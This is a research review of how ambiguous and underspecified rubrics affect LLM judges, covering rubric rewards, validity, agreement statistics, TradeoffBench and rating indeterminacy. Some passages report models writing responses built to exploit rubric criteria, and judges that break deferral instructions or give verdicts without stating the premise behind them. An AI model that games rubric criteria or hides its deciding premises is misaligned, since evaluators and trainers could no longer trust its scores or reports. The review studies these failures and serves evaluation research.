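# Ambiguity and underspecification in natural-language rubrics: what to evaluate and how to evaluate it

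## What a rubric says and what it leaves to the judge

A rubric is a written set of criteria, with or without scoring instructions, for judging a piece of work. Rubrics come from education, where they turn a teacher's unspoken sense of quality into standards that another teacher can apply. Researchers now also use them to judge the output of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Each criterion names one quality or requirement, which may be as broad as helpfulness or as narrow as "states the dose". Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, distinguish holistic scoring, in which the evaluator gives one overall mark, from analytic scoring, in which the evaluator marks each criterion separately. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) adds that evaluators should be able to apply each criterion independently and reproduce the result. They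 may not be able to reproduce it when a criterion uses an ordinary word such as "helpful".

The evaluator is often a language model too, prompted or trained to score or compare responses. Such a model is called an LLM judge or, in some papers, an autorater. It receives one or more responses, the criteria and sometimes a reference answer, and it returns a score, a ranking or a label. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) reports that LLM judges are now used to evaluate models, improve them and build datasets.

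Measurement is the older use of rubrics. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) draws on a benchmark of more than 1,200 legal tasks, each with source documents and a human-written rubric. ResearcherBench, which Rao and Callison-Burch use to test their software, has 65 research questions and 931 criteria weighted from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (a core finding). A system's score on a question is the weighted share of criteria that its answer meets.

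In training, the same kind of score becomes a reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that responses with high rewards become more likely, and Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward for a response y to a request x as

r(x, y) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

where s_k is the judge's score on criterion k and w_k is the weight of that criterion. A badly written criterion in a benchmark misleads whoever consults the results. In a reward it alters the model.

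*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats one judge model with two different rubrics as two different evaluators. In its example of a loose rubric, the judge is instructed to reward "helpful, factual, and clear" answers. The judge may give a high score to a fluent answer that invents a 60-day return window for electronics, even though the shop's policy allows 30 days.

### One request and two replies

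That answer was wrong, and with a better rubric the judge might have caught the error. In other cases, neither response contains an error, but it is still unclear which is better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which it is unclear which of two replies is more helpful. A user asks, "How can I get to campus?" One reply offers two options, walking and the bus, and notes that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. The other recommends a single option in no more than twelve words and does not mention cost.

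Which reply is better depends first on whose aims count. A visitor who is late for an interview wants an instruction. A student on a tight budget wants to know that walking costs nothing, and the university that runs the chatbot may have its own aims, such as fewer cars at the gate. The period also matters. The bus fare is trivial for a single trip, but over a year of commuting it may be the most useful fact in either reply. Even after someone has settled both points, they still have to weigh completeness against brevity.

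Pan and colleagues quantify that last conflict by splitting the comparison into four pass-or-fail criteria. The two-option reply passes on naming two options and mentioning cost, while the short reply passes on selecting one option and on length. If the first two criteria carry a weight of 0.35 each and the other two carry 0.15 each, the two-option reply wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights reverses the result. The judge has scored every criterion correctly in both cases, and the criteria give no reason to prefer either set of weights.

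### Writing the criterion four times

The table gives four versions of the criterion to show how much of this better wording can settle. Each version keeps the text of the one above it and adds one thing.

| What the version adds | Added wording | What the addition concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Judge which reply is more helpful." | Target |
| Definition | "A helpful reply lets the person who asked make today's trip to campus. It is complete and brief." | Target |
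| Score descriptions | "Completeness: 3 = two or more ways to travel, with some mention of cost; 2 = two or more ways, no cost; 1 = one way or none. Brevity: 3 = up to 12 words; 2 = 13 to 30 words; 1 = more than 30 words." | Procedure |
| Aggregation rule | "Double the completeness score and add the brevity score. The higher total wins." | Procedure |

The target is the quality the judge assesses, given by the criterion's name and definition. The procedure is how the judge assesses it, including what evidence counts, what earns each score and how to handle edge cases. The definition in the table specifies whose aims count (the asker's) and over what period (today), but it leaves the judge to decide how much information makes a reply complete. A score description specifies this by stating, in a sentence, what a response must be like to earn a given score. The aggregation rule then combines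 the verdicts on several criteria into one score or winner.

On these scales, the two-option reply, at 15 words, scores 3 for completeness and 2 for brevity, and the short reply scores 1 and 3. The rule in the table doubles the completeness score, so the two-option reply wins 8 to 5. If the author had tripled the brevity score instead, the short reply would have won 10 to 9, with the same definition and score descriptions.

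Target and procedure are harder to separate than they appear in the table. The score descriptions reward a reply for listing several ways to travel, but someone who took "complete" to mean "complete enough to act on" would have preferred a reply that gave the name of the bus stop and the departure time. Rewarding the list narrows the target without changing the definition, so a reader who checks only the definition will miss the change.

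Published evaluations mix these versions. Chehbouni and colleagues compared the instructions that different papers gave for one criterion, fluency, on SummEval, a set of machine-written news summaries with human ratings. The original annotators were asked whether the individual sentences were well written and grammatical, and they scored five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5, comparing them with one another. One later paper gave its LLM judge its own definition, which added spelling and word choice, and described each score on a three-point scale. Another copied the original definition but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", which Chehbouni and colleagues point out is a vocal communication disorder. A third gave no definition and asked either for the more fluent of two summaries or for a score from 1 to 10. All of these papers report their results as "fluency", although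 they use different procedures and some of them measure different things.

Some rubrics specify more. The judge prompts in *PersonalPlan* (2026), a study of tutoring systems for programming, describe concrete behaviour for scores of 5, 3 and 1 and state an aggregation rule. They don't describe scores of 2 and 4, so the judge has to interpolate.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification

The campus example has different kinds of gaps, which need different repairs. A wording is ambiguous if it has two or more readings. "Complete" is ambiguous in the definition above because it can mean that a reply covers the available ways to travel or that it contains everything the user needs to follow the advice. The two-option reply does well on the first reading and poorly on the second, since it leaves out where the bus stops and when it runs.

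A wording is vague if it has one reading but no sharp boundary. "Brief" is vague because everyone takes it to mean "short", but no exact word count separates short replies from longer ones. The twelve-word limit removes the doubt, but it also draws an arbitrary line between replies of twelve and thirteen words.

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, illustrate ambiguity with "harmful", which may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and vagueness with "tall", which refers to one property but sets no exact height. A word can be both ambiguous and vague. Even after a rubric defines "harmful" as emotional harm, it may be unclear whether a given remark is harmful enough. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore warn that defining terms deals with ambiguity but does not always remove vagueness, and that a judge with a detailed rubric still meets borderline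 cases. They mostly discuss the two together because both carry the risks they are concerned with. A rubric writer can choose between readings by defining the term, but needs a threshold or worked examples to set a boundary.

A rubric is underspecified if it omits a decision that the judge must make to reach a verdict, even if every word in it is clear. The first three versions of the helpfulness criterion lack a rule for trading completeness against brevity. All four leave open whether the judge may look up evidence, such as whether the bus runs today. They also lack a criterion for accuracy, so a reply that recommends a discontinued bus line incurs no penalty. *The Coverage Selection Gap* identifies such omissions as a separate source of evaluation failure, since a judge cannot apply a criterion that is not in its rubric.

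Rubric authors don't necessarily need to close every gap. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that open wording is often useful because it leaves people room to deliberate and to contest a decision. They worry that a model will silently pick one reading and present the result as though it followed from the text. They point to a content-moderation pipeline that runs each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy, as a sign that the text needs work. This seems sensible for a moderation team, but it is harder to do in a training run that scores responses in bulk.

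### Criterion, request and rater

An author can reduce the openness in a criterion by rewriting it, but some openness comes from the user's request. The request "How can I get to campus?" leaves out the starting point, the time of day and whether the user can walk far. A judge with the fourth version of the criterion still has to assume these facts or ignore them. Rewording the criterion can't supply them, but an author can tell the judge what to assume, or give credit to a reply that asks where the user is starting from. Under the fourth version, a reply that only asks a question earns the lowest score for completeness because it names no way to travel.

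A rubric can also leave room for the rater's values. Suppose two raters know exactly where the user lives and agree on what every word in the rubric means. They may still disagree if one thinks a good assistant lays out the options and lets the user choose, while the other thinks it should spare the user the choice. More precise wording can tell both raters which view to apply, but that means deciding whose values count rather than clarifying the rubric. Gur-Arieh and colleagues make this point against researchers who treat disagreement between judges as noise. They argue that when a principle has several reasonable moral readings, agreement among judges may only hide the choice between them.

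In practice the sources are hard to tell apart, though studies of human raters find that people read words like "helpful" differently. Pan and colleagues tested a fixed rule on MultiPref, a dataset in which several people scored the same responses on separate criteria and also gave an overall preference. The rule declared a winner only if one response was better on some criterion and worse on none. When the rule used a rater's own criterion scores, it contradicted that rater's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When it used the average of the other raters' scores, it did so in 28.8%. The rule and the responses stayed the same, so the change came from the people who supplied the scores. We can't tell from these results whether those people understood the criteria differently or cared about different things.

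### From a broad concept to a score

Social scientists faced these problems long before anyone evaluated chatbots, when they tried to measure things like democracy. In *Measurement Validity*, a political science paper, Adcock and Collier (2001) describe four levels between an idea and a number. The background concept is the whole range of meanings people attach to a word. The systematized concept is the specific formulation a researcher adopts, usually with an explicit definition. Indicators are the scoring procedures, and scores are the results of applying them to cases. The background and systematized concepts are nearly the same for "triangle", but for "democracy" the researcher has to choose among rival meanings and defend the choice. Odd scores may also lead a researcher to revise an indicator, or even the definition.

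*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, adapts this scheme and calls the third level the measurement instrument. The evaluator decides what to measure and why when turning the background concept into the systematized one, then decides how to measure it when creating the instrument. The paper's example is text that demeans social groups. The researcher first chooses the groups and a definition, then looks for observable signs, such as sentences that equate a group with an animal or a disease. The number of times each sign occurs becomes a variable, and the sum of these variables is the measurement. These steps are all part of the systematized concept. To create the instrument, the researcher then chooses annotators, writes guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and runs pilot studies to find ambiguities.

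The helpfulness criterion fits the same chain. Its name alone stands for the background concept, and its definition begins to systematize that concept. The score descriptions and the judge model that applies them belong to the instrument. Wallach and colleagues split the aggregation rule, assigning the decision about how the parts combine to the systematized concept and only the procedure that carries it out to the instrument. On their account, giving completeness double weight is partly a claim about what helpfulness is. The table above classifies the aggregation rule as procedure, which describes where the rule is applied, but its author still needs a reason for it that comes from the target.

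Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping in language models. Both define stereotypes only at a high level, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves, for instance, whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts. Another problem is that outsiders find instruments hard to engage with. A patient or a policymaker can argue about a definition of a helpful medical answer, but probably not about a scoring prompt and a weighted sum.

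### Reliability and validity

Scores are reliable if repeating the same procedure gives the same result, and valid if they capture the concept they are supposed to capture. Adcock and Collier link reliability to random error and validity to systematic error. They note that methodologists disagree about whether scores must be reliable to be valid, since some hold that unreliable scores can still be valid if they are right on average.

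The reverse case matters more for rubrics, because a judge can be consistent and wrong. If every judge model rewards the invented 60-day return window, they all agree on the wrong answer. Roy and colleagues measured both judge agreement and resistance to exploitation for six methods of producing rubrics. To test resistance, they had one model write responses meant to score highly on a criterion while violating its intent, and a separate model confirm which attempts had succeeded. The method with the highest agreement among judges was not the hardest to exploit.

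Chehbouni and colleagues complain that research on LLM judges has concentrated on reliability. When researchers do examine validity, they mostly test convergent validity by checking whether a judge's scores correlate with an accepted measure, here human ratings. That check is only as good as the ratings, and annotators have often worked from vague instructions or without definitions of the criteria. Wallach and colleagues recommend other checks as well, including content validity, which is whether the definition and the instrument cover the salient parts of the concept. The helpfulness criterion ignores accuracy, which is a problem of content validity.

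The distinction also helps in deciding how to fix a rubric. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) argues that when a measure of bias is unreliable, the theory behind it may be sound and only the implementation may need work, whereas an invalid measure may turn out to measure something else quite well. Similarly, poor reliability in a rubric is a reason to check the procedure first. Poor validity can come from a definition that doesn't capture the intended quality or from score descriptions that don't match a good definition.

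### What the agreement statistics measure

Most of the evidence on rubrics comes as a statistic of agreement. Inter-judge agreement compares LLM judges with one another, and human agreement compares a judge's verdicts with those of human raters. The simplest figure is the percentage of identical verdicts, which flatters judges who nearly always give the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement between two raters, subtracts the agreement that their habits would produce by chance, and divides by the largest improvement on chance that was possible:

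κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges label 100 replies as helpful or not helpful. Both say "helpful" for 70 replies and both say "not helpful" for 10, so observed agreement is 0.80. They disagree on the other 20, and each judge says "helpful" for 10 of those, which makes 80 "helpful" labels per judge. Two judges who each said "helpful" at random 80% of the time would agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of cases. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. Here it is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If each judge had used the two labels equally often, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60. Rao and Callison-Burch report a case from ResearcherBench in which two judges gave the same verdict on 78.5% of criterion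 decisions, but kappa was only 0.53.

Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement beyond chance, and equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Unlike the basic kappa, it works with any number of raters, allows missing ratings, and can count a gap between 1 and 5 as worse than a gap between 4 and 5. Roy and colleagues use it to compare three judge models at once.

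A rank correlation, such as Spearman's rho, measures how closely two judges agree on the order of responses. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, and it is not affected by how generous each judge is. If one judge scores three responses 2, 3 and 4 and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, the rank correlation is 1 even though the judges disagree on every score.

On a set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch compared an LLM judge with reference labels on four graded criteria, including helpfulness. The judge matched the exact label in only 38% to 58% of cases, depending on the criterion, but it was within one step in 85% to 93%, and the rank correlations were between 0.70 and 0.79. Its overall scores were too high. Someone could probably still use this judge to find out which of two chatbots is better, but not to decide whether a model's average helpfulness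 reaches 4, the minimum for release, because the inflated scores would let some models pass that should fail.

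## Formal analyses: when a written rubric does not determine the verdict

Agreement statistics compare a judge's verdicts with other verdicts, so they don't show whether the winner follows from the rubric. Two judges can agree on a winner that nothing in the rubric favours. Once someone has written down the criterion scores and the permitted ways of combining them, it is possible to determine exactly whether the winner follows from the rubric.

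### Winners that hold under every permitted weighting

Pan and colleagues represent a comparison between two responses, A and B, as a vector x with one entry per criterion. An entry is positive if A is better on that criterion, negative if B is better and zero if they are equal. A weighting w gives each criterion a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to 1. A's lead over B is then

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

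where d is the number of criteria. Rubrics seldom fix a single weighting, so the model works with the set of all weightings that the rubric allows, which Pan and colleagues call admissible. A rubric that only lists its criteria allows every weighting. If it also puts accuracy above brevity, it excludes the weightings that favour brevity. The rubric supports A as the winner only if A's lead is positive under every admissible weighting, and it supports B only if the lead is negative under every one. To check, an evaluator computes the smallest and the largest possible lead.

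In the campus example, two criteria favour the two-option reply and two favour the short one, so x = (+1, +1, −1, −1). The two-option reply wins by 0.70 to 0.30, a lead of +0.40, and swapping the weights changes the lead to −0.40. If the rubric allows both weightings and every weighting between them, it supports neither reply over the other.

Because the weights add up to 1, the lead equals 2s − 1, where s is the combined weight of the two criteria that favour the two-option reply. That reply therefore wins only if s is more than one half. An author can settle the verdict without choosing exact weights. For example, stating that these two criteria carry at least 60% of the weight guarantees a lead of at least 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.20. Giving all four criteria equal weight produces a lead of zero and no winner.

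Either reply could win the campus comparison. In other undecided comparisons, one response can win or tie but never lose, because the range of possible leads ends at zero. If the lead is zero under every admissible weighting, restricting the weights further will not produce a winner. Pan and colleagues point out that a human evaluator may still have a preference in that case.

In this model, a new trade-off rule can decide open cases without overturning settled ones, as long as the criteria and their scoring stay the same. The rule excludes some of the weightings that the rubric allowed, and a winner that leads under every weighting in the original set also leads under every weighting that remains.

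The most cautious version of the rule allows every weighting in which all the weights are above zero. A response then wins only by dominance, meaning it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. This version excludes zero weights because they could remove the only criterion on which the dominant response is better. If each response is better on at least one criterion, which we call a conflict, the rule gives no verdict.

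All of this assumes that strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. But many rubrics contain a requirement that works as a veto, so a response that invents a returns policy fails however brief it is. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that vetoes, strict priority orders and interactions between criteria need separate rules. Someone also has to translate the rubric's prose into a set of weightings before the calculation, which can't resolve ambiguity in the wording. For example, "Accuracy matters most" could mean that accuracy has the largest single weight, that it outweighs everything else together, or that it is a veto.

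### TradeoffBench

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark, TradeoffBench, to test whether LLM judges withhold a verdict when the rubric doesn't support one. It uses simple tasks such as additions and unit conversions, and each pair of responses has known results on five pass-or-fail criteria: correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. One task is to say which of 66 and 11 is larger. Both responses answer 66, in the right format and with the required word. One includes both supporting facts that the rubric requires but exceeds the nine-word limit, while the other stays within the limit but leaves out a fact, so completeness and concision conflict. Of the 4,200 pairs in the main test, 1,345 are conflicts. The rest are controls, made up of 2,566 pairs in which one response dominates and 289 in which the two have identical results.

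In the main test, the judges see only a list showing, for each criterion, which response did better or whether the two were equal, and not the responses themselves. The prompt gives a rule that covers every case: the judge must name the dominant response if there is one, answer "equal" if the responses are equal on every criterion, and answer "underdetermined" if the criteria conflict. It must not infer weights, priorities or a majority rule. A judge that names a winner when the criteria conflict has therefore failed to follow an instruction, and the error can't come from misreading the responses.

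Six open-weight models, run without a reasoning step, got every control right. They still named winners in some of the conflicts, from 9% for Mistral-Small-24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B.

These figures overstate how often the models preferred a response regardless of how it was presented. Of the 2,233 winners that the six models originally picked, only 577 won again when Pan and colleagues swapped the labels of the two responses. All 577 were ahead on more criteria than their rivals, so the models behaved as though applying the majority rule that the prompt had banned. The other verdicts depended on presentation. GLM-4-9B chose whichever response was labeled A in 766 of the 1,345 conflicts, which accounts for most of its 81%.

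Judges almost stopped breaking the rule to defer when they wrote out intermediate steps before answering. Three models that did this judged every possible combination of results on five criteria. They broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgements on conflicts and passed all 3,402 controls, so they weren't simply refusing to choose.

In another experiment, Pan and colleagues tested what a judge does without such a rule. They gave GPT-6.1-sol, a hosted frontier model, the full text of the responses in 200 conflicts, each in both orders, for 400 presentations. When instructed to defer, the model never named a winner. When the prompt left the trade-offs unspecified, the model named a winner in 176 presentations, although its own criterion scores showed a conflict every time. In 119 of those (29.8% of the 400), it didn't state the premise that decided its choice, such as that completeness matters more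 than concision.

The model didn't violate its instructions by naming a winner, because the prompt hadn't told it to defer. Its error was leaving out the premise behind that choice, which Pan and colleagues call silent value completion. They use the term for the unsupported decision and make no claim about the model's internal reasoning. The instruction may not be the only cause of the drop from 176 winners to none, because the output format changed too. The judge reported criterion scores when the trade-offs were unspecified, but returned only a verdict under the explicit rule.

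| Judges | Material | Instruction for conflicts | Winners named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models without reasoning | Full responses | Say which response is better overall, or call a tie | 97% to 100% of 849 conflicts |
| Six models without reasoning | Criterion results only | Defer | 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts |
| Three models with reasoning | Criterion results only | Defer | 2 of 9,720 judgements |
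| GPT-6.1-sol | Full responses | Defer | 0 of 400 presentations |
| GPT-6.1-sol | Full responses | Trade-offs unspecified | 176 of 400, of which 119 had no stated premise |

The top row is closest to everyday use, where a prompt lists some criteria and asks for the better response. The models almost never called a tie. But the conflicts in TradeoffBench are artificial, so these percentages don't show how often conflicts occur in real evaluations.

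### Two audits of human scores

Human ratings give some idea of how often criteria conflict. In HUMAINE, people compared chatbots on four criteria (task performance, communication style, interaction, and trust and safety) and also named an overall winner. Dominance decided 78% of the 30,425 comparisons. When dominance gave a winner and the person also named one, the two differed in only 0.9% of cases. Most comparisons therefore needed no trade-off rule, but dominance left several thousand undecided.

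Pan and colleagues then added a partial rule under which every criterion weighs between 0.20 and 0.40. If three criteria favour A and one favours B, the lone criterion can weigh at most 0.40 and the other three at least 0.60, so A wins by at least 0.20. If two criteria favour A, one favours B and the fourth is equal, the two may together weigh only 0.40, which the one favouring B can match, so the rule doesn't pick a winner. The rule decided another 756 comparisons, or 2.5% of the total. Although these verdicts followed from the declared weights, they contradicted the person's overall winner in 3.9% of the comparisons where the person had one, about four times the rate for dominance.

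A partial rule can also express a concern about one criterion. In one variant, trust and safety may weigh up to 0.55. When it is the only criterion favouring B, the other three may weigh as little as 0.45 together, so A no longer wins under every weighting. The variant gives no verdict in the 238 comparisons of this kind and still decides the other 518. Whoever writes such a rule has to justify the upper limit of 0.55 but doesn't have to choose an exact weight for trust and safety.

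Inferring people's weights from their earlier choices worked less well. Using MultiPref again, the researchers took up to four conflicts that each rater had already resolved and kept only the weightings that fitted those choices. For two of the 80 raters, no weighting fitted. The method decided 110 further comparisons. The rater had a clear preference in 106 of these, and the method contradicted it in 16. Using up to eight earlier conflicts per rater did not improve the results. The raters may not have stable weights, or they may not choose by adding up weighted scores. There was also little data, with about two usable conflicts per rater under the limit of four.

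On MultiPref, raters' overall preferences contradicted the criterion scores far more often when those scores were other people's averages instead of the rater's own. Averaging might have caused this, so Pan and colleagues repeated the comparison with the scores of a single other rater, and the gap stayed at about 29 percentage points. The 0.6% contradiction rate with raters' own scores may be misleadingly low, however, because a rater who gives both the criterion scores and the overall preference may adjust one to fit the other.

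LLM judges can also differ from human raters on the criterion scores. On 23 MultiPref pairs, all four human raters agreed on which response was better on each criterion, but different criteria favored different responses. Four reasoning judges received these pairs with an instruction to defer when the criteria conflicted. GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations, and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B did so in 25 of 29. Each of these verdicts followed correctly from the judge's own criterion scores, which showed dominance where the raters' scores showed a conflict. The sample is small, but it shows why a perfect aggregation rule isn't enough. The judge may have misread the responses or interpreted "helpful" differently from the raters, and the rule can't distinguish between these causes.

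### Several reasonable ratings for one response

So far each criterion score has been a single value, but a careful rater may think more than one value is reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this condition rating indeterminacy. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a workshop paper on the same problem, traces it to instructions that lack the context needed to infer what the speaker meant or that use a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". Most evaluations hide the condition because they use forced choice, which makes the rater pick one option.

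In an earlier version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), Guerdan and colleagues describe what forced choice leaves out. They define a rater's response set as all the options that the rater considers reasonable. For a yes-or-no question there are three possible response sets: only yes, only no, and both. Let θ be the list of the shares of raters who hold each set, and let F be a matrix of the probabilities that a rater with a given set picks each option when forced. Leaving aside careless mistakes, which the authors model with another matrix, the shares of answers that an evaluator observes are Fθ. For a yes-or-no question this means

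share answering yes = θ_yes + p × θ_both

where p is the probability that a rater who accepts both answers picks yes.

An evaluator who has only forced choices can't determine which answers each rater would accept. Suppose 30% of raters answer yes. Perhaps 30% accept only yes and 70% accept only no, which is a sharp disagreement. Or every rater might accept both answers and 30% happen to pick yes, in which case they all agree that either answer is acceptable. Infinitely many mixtures in between produce the same 30%.

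This can make the worse of two judges look better. Suppose a platform asks whether a chatbot's reply is harmful and removes the reply if at least half of its raters would accept "harmful" as a reasonable rating. The table gives invented figures for one reply. The figures for the judges are shares of repeated runs.

| | Accepts only "harmful" | Accepts only "not harmful" | Accepts both | Answers "harmful" when forced | Accepts "harmful" at all |
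|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Judge A | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Judge B | 30% | 40% | 30% | 60% | 60% |

When forced to choose, human raters who accept both ratings answer "not harmful", whereas Judge B answers "harmful". On forced choices, Judge A matches the humans exactly and Judge B is off by 30 percentage points. An evaluator who takes the majority answer as the correct label will record "not harmful", which also favors Judge A. But 60% of the raters accept "harmful", so the platform's policy is to remove the reply. Only Judge B's response sets lead to that decision. The evaluator has rejected Judge B, whose response sets match the raters', because it answers "harmful" when it accepts both ratings.

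Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The tasks covered properties such as relevance, fluency and factual consistency. In the experiments that the earlier version describes, each model rated every item ten times with a forced-choice prompt and ten times with a prompt that asked for all reasonable ratings. The models differed a great deal in how they handled doubtful cases. On the fluency of news summaries, the estimated probability that a model would also accept the positive rating after choosing the negative one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. (For the human raters in the table above it is 30/70, or 0.43.)

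The existing datasets contained no response sets from humans, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed a value of that probability for the human raters and repeated the analysis over the range they had found among the models. They then selected the best judge by various agreement measures and tested it on filtering content or estimating how common a property is. In the published results, judges selected by forced choice performed up to 31% worse than those selected by response sets. In one case, a measure based on forced choices ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. In another task, both methods selected the same judge.

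These results show that the misranking can happen and can be large, but not how large it is in practice, which depends on how often real raters would accept a second answer. Finding out needn't take many ratings, since 100 items with both kinds of rating were nearly as useful as a full set in the experiments. A remedy that takes less effort is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters always to use it when they find both answers reasonable. The options then match the response sets, so a forced choice loses no information. Guerdan and colleagues limit their method to ratings with separate options, so it doesn't cover a judge that scores factuality from 1 to 100.

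### When a model settles the meaning

An extra option lets a rater record doubt, but it doesn't determine who should resolve it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry that a model will silently choose one of several legitimate readings and bypass the ways people would normally argue about the choice. They call this ambiguity collapse, and they exclude words that have one clearly correct sense in context.

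One of their examples is *Snell*, an insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom consulted ChatGPT on the word's ordinary meaning. Its unqualified answer was that the installation can count, but some other prompts produced the opposite answer. A judge would ordinarily compare rival definitions, such as shaping land for its looks or maintaining its natural features, and publish reasons for preferring one, which later courts could criticise.

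The same thing can happen with a rubric. OpenAI proposed a detailed rubric for detecting political bias in ChatGPT, with a model as the judge. The judge has to look for faults such as uneven coverage, but the rubric relies on terms like "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which people from different political traditions understand differently. If several readings are defensible, the text of the rubric doesn't determine which one to use, and whoever chooses one is making a value judgement. The resulting bias score looks like a finding about the response, and its readers can't know that it depends on such a choice, let alone contest it.

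One could object that every decision requires choosing a reading. A moderator must keep a post or remove it, and a human moderator would have had to interpret the policy too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept much of this. They say that models frequently need to choose a reading to be useful, and that the choice is worrying only when it causes one of the harms they describe. They think models differ because people can consult them cheaply on a vast scale and tend to treat their answers as final, and because a model's choice usually lacks the traceable reasoning and right of appeal that an institution provides.

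For rubrics, the missing procedure is the most convincing of these arguments. Scale doesn't separate models from people, because a scoring manual for human raters also imposes one reading on thousands of cases. The paper says only that readers "perhaps" defer more to models than to other people, which is an empirical question. The missing procedure is a clearer difference, because a scoring manual has an author and a text that others can object to, while a judge model's reading of "legitimate viewpoint" may not be written down anywhere.

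The reply also equates reaching a verdict with fixing a meaning. Courts often separate the two by deciding a case narrowly on its facts, or by declining to rule on a dispute that isn't ready for decision. An evaluator can do something similar. In 2023 a new law required an Iowa school district to screen its library for books that depict "sex acts", and the district used ChatGPT to do it. The Bible is a borderline case, and a yes or a no hides that. If the answer had been "both are reasonable", the librarian would have known to look at the passages and consider the law's purpose.

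When a judge must give a verdict, it can justifiably choose one reading of the rubric, but the need to decide is no reason to omit the premise behind that choice. GPT-6.1-sol sometimes stated its premise without being asked. On MultiPref pairs with unspecified trade-offs, it named a winner 36 times even though its own criterion scores conflicted, and it stated a premise in 29 of those cases. On the conflicts in TradeoffBench, it stated one in at most a third of its verdicts. A stated premise may not be what actually produced the verdict, but a reader can still reject it.

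Gur-Arieh and colleagues offer a conceptual argument with illustrations, but they don't measure how often a collapsed reading does harm. It probably does little for many criteria. Two readings of "concise" will usually favour the same response, and debating every such ambiguity would take a team too long. Their argument is strongest for criteria such as bias or harm, where people disagree about the reading and care about the difference.

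### Changing the procedure can change the target

The score descriptions for the campus replies narrowed the target even though the definition stayed the same. The formal analyses suggest a broader objection, that target and procedure can't be fully separated.

In the invented moderation example, 30% of raters chose "harmful" when they had to pick one rating, and 60% included it in their response sets. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how many raters choose "harmful" and the second measures how many would accept it. Judge B is better only because the platform's policy refers to what raters would accept. A platform whose policy followed the majority's single answer would be right to prefer Judge A. When Guerdan and colleagues call a selection suboptimal, they are assuming that response sets are the true benchmark.

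Aggregation raises the same problem. Allowing safety a weight of up to 0.55 changes which of two chatbots counts as better overall, even though the weight looks like a setting in the scoring procedure. Wallach and colleagues would treat the choice of weight as part of defining the concept. Pan and colleagues' view similarly implies that if the winner depends on an added trade-off, the verdict follows from that new premise and not from the original rubric.

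The objection goes too far if it means that every change of procedure creates a new target, because then every procedure would measure its target perfectly. GLM-4-9B often chose whichever response was labelled A. The label is not part of anyone's definition of a better response, so correcting for it improves the procedure without changing the target. The same is true of correcting a judge that miscounts words against a fixed limit. Changing the limit from 12 words to 30 is not a correction of this kind, because people who accept the definition of "brief" could reasonably disagree about the change.

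That suggests a rough test. If everyone who accepts the definition would regard a change as a correction, the change affects only the procedure. If some of them could object that the new version rewards the wrong thing, the change has also altered the target, at least in part. The test depends on having a definition, and a rubric that contains only the word "helpful" barely provides one.

The test also affects how to read experiments on rubric wording. Suppose researchers add score descriptions to a judge's prompt and its agreement with human raters rises. The judge may be applying the same criterion more accurately, or the descriptions may have replaced the criterion with one closer to what those raters had in mind. Agreement would rise in either case, so to tell them apart, the researchers would also need humans to rate the responses under both versions of the instructions. If the human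 ratings shift too, the new wording has changed what people take the criterion to mean.

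## Agreement studies: how human raters read vague and detailed criteria

Published datasets of human ratings usually come with a single version of the instructions, so they show how much people agree when they follow the same text, but not what changing the wording would do. These instructions range from one undefined word to an official grading regulation.

### Helpfulness in early preference data

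Preference datasets record which of two model responses people prefer, and developers use them to train reward models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) left "helpful" undefined on purpose, because they wanted to test a training method rather than prescribe a meaning. Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models, saw two responses at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. In separate sessions, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The researchers hoped that varied judgements from many people would be worth as much as a smaller, heavily checked dataset. They told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses with dead web links.

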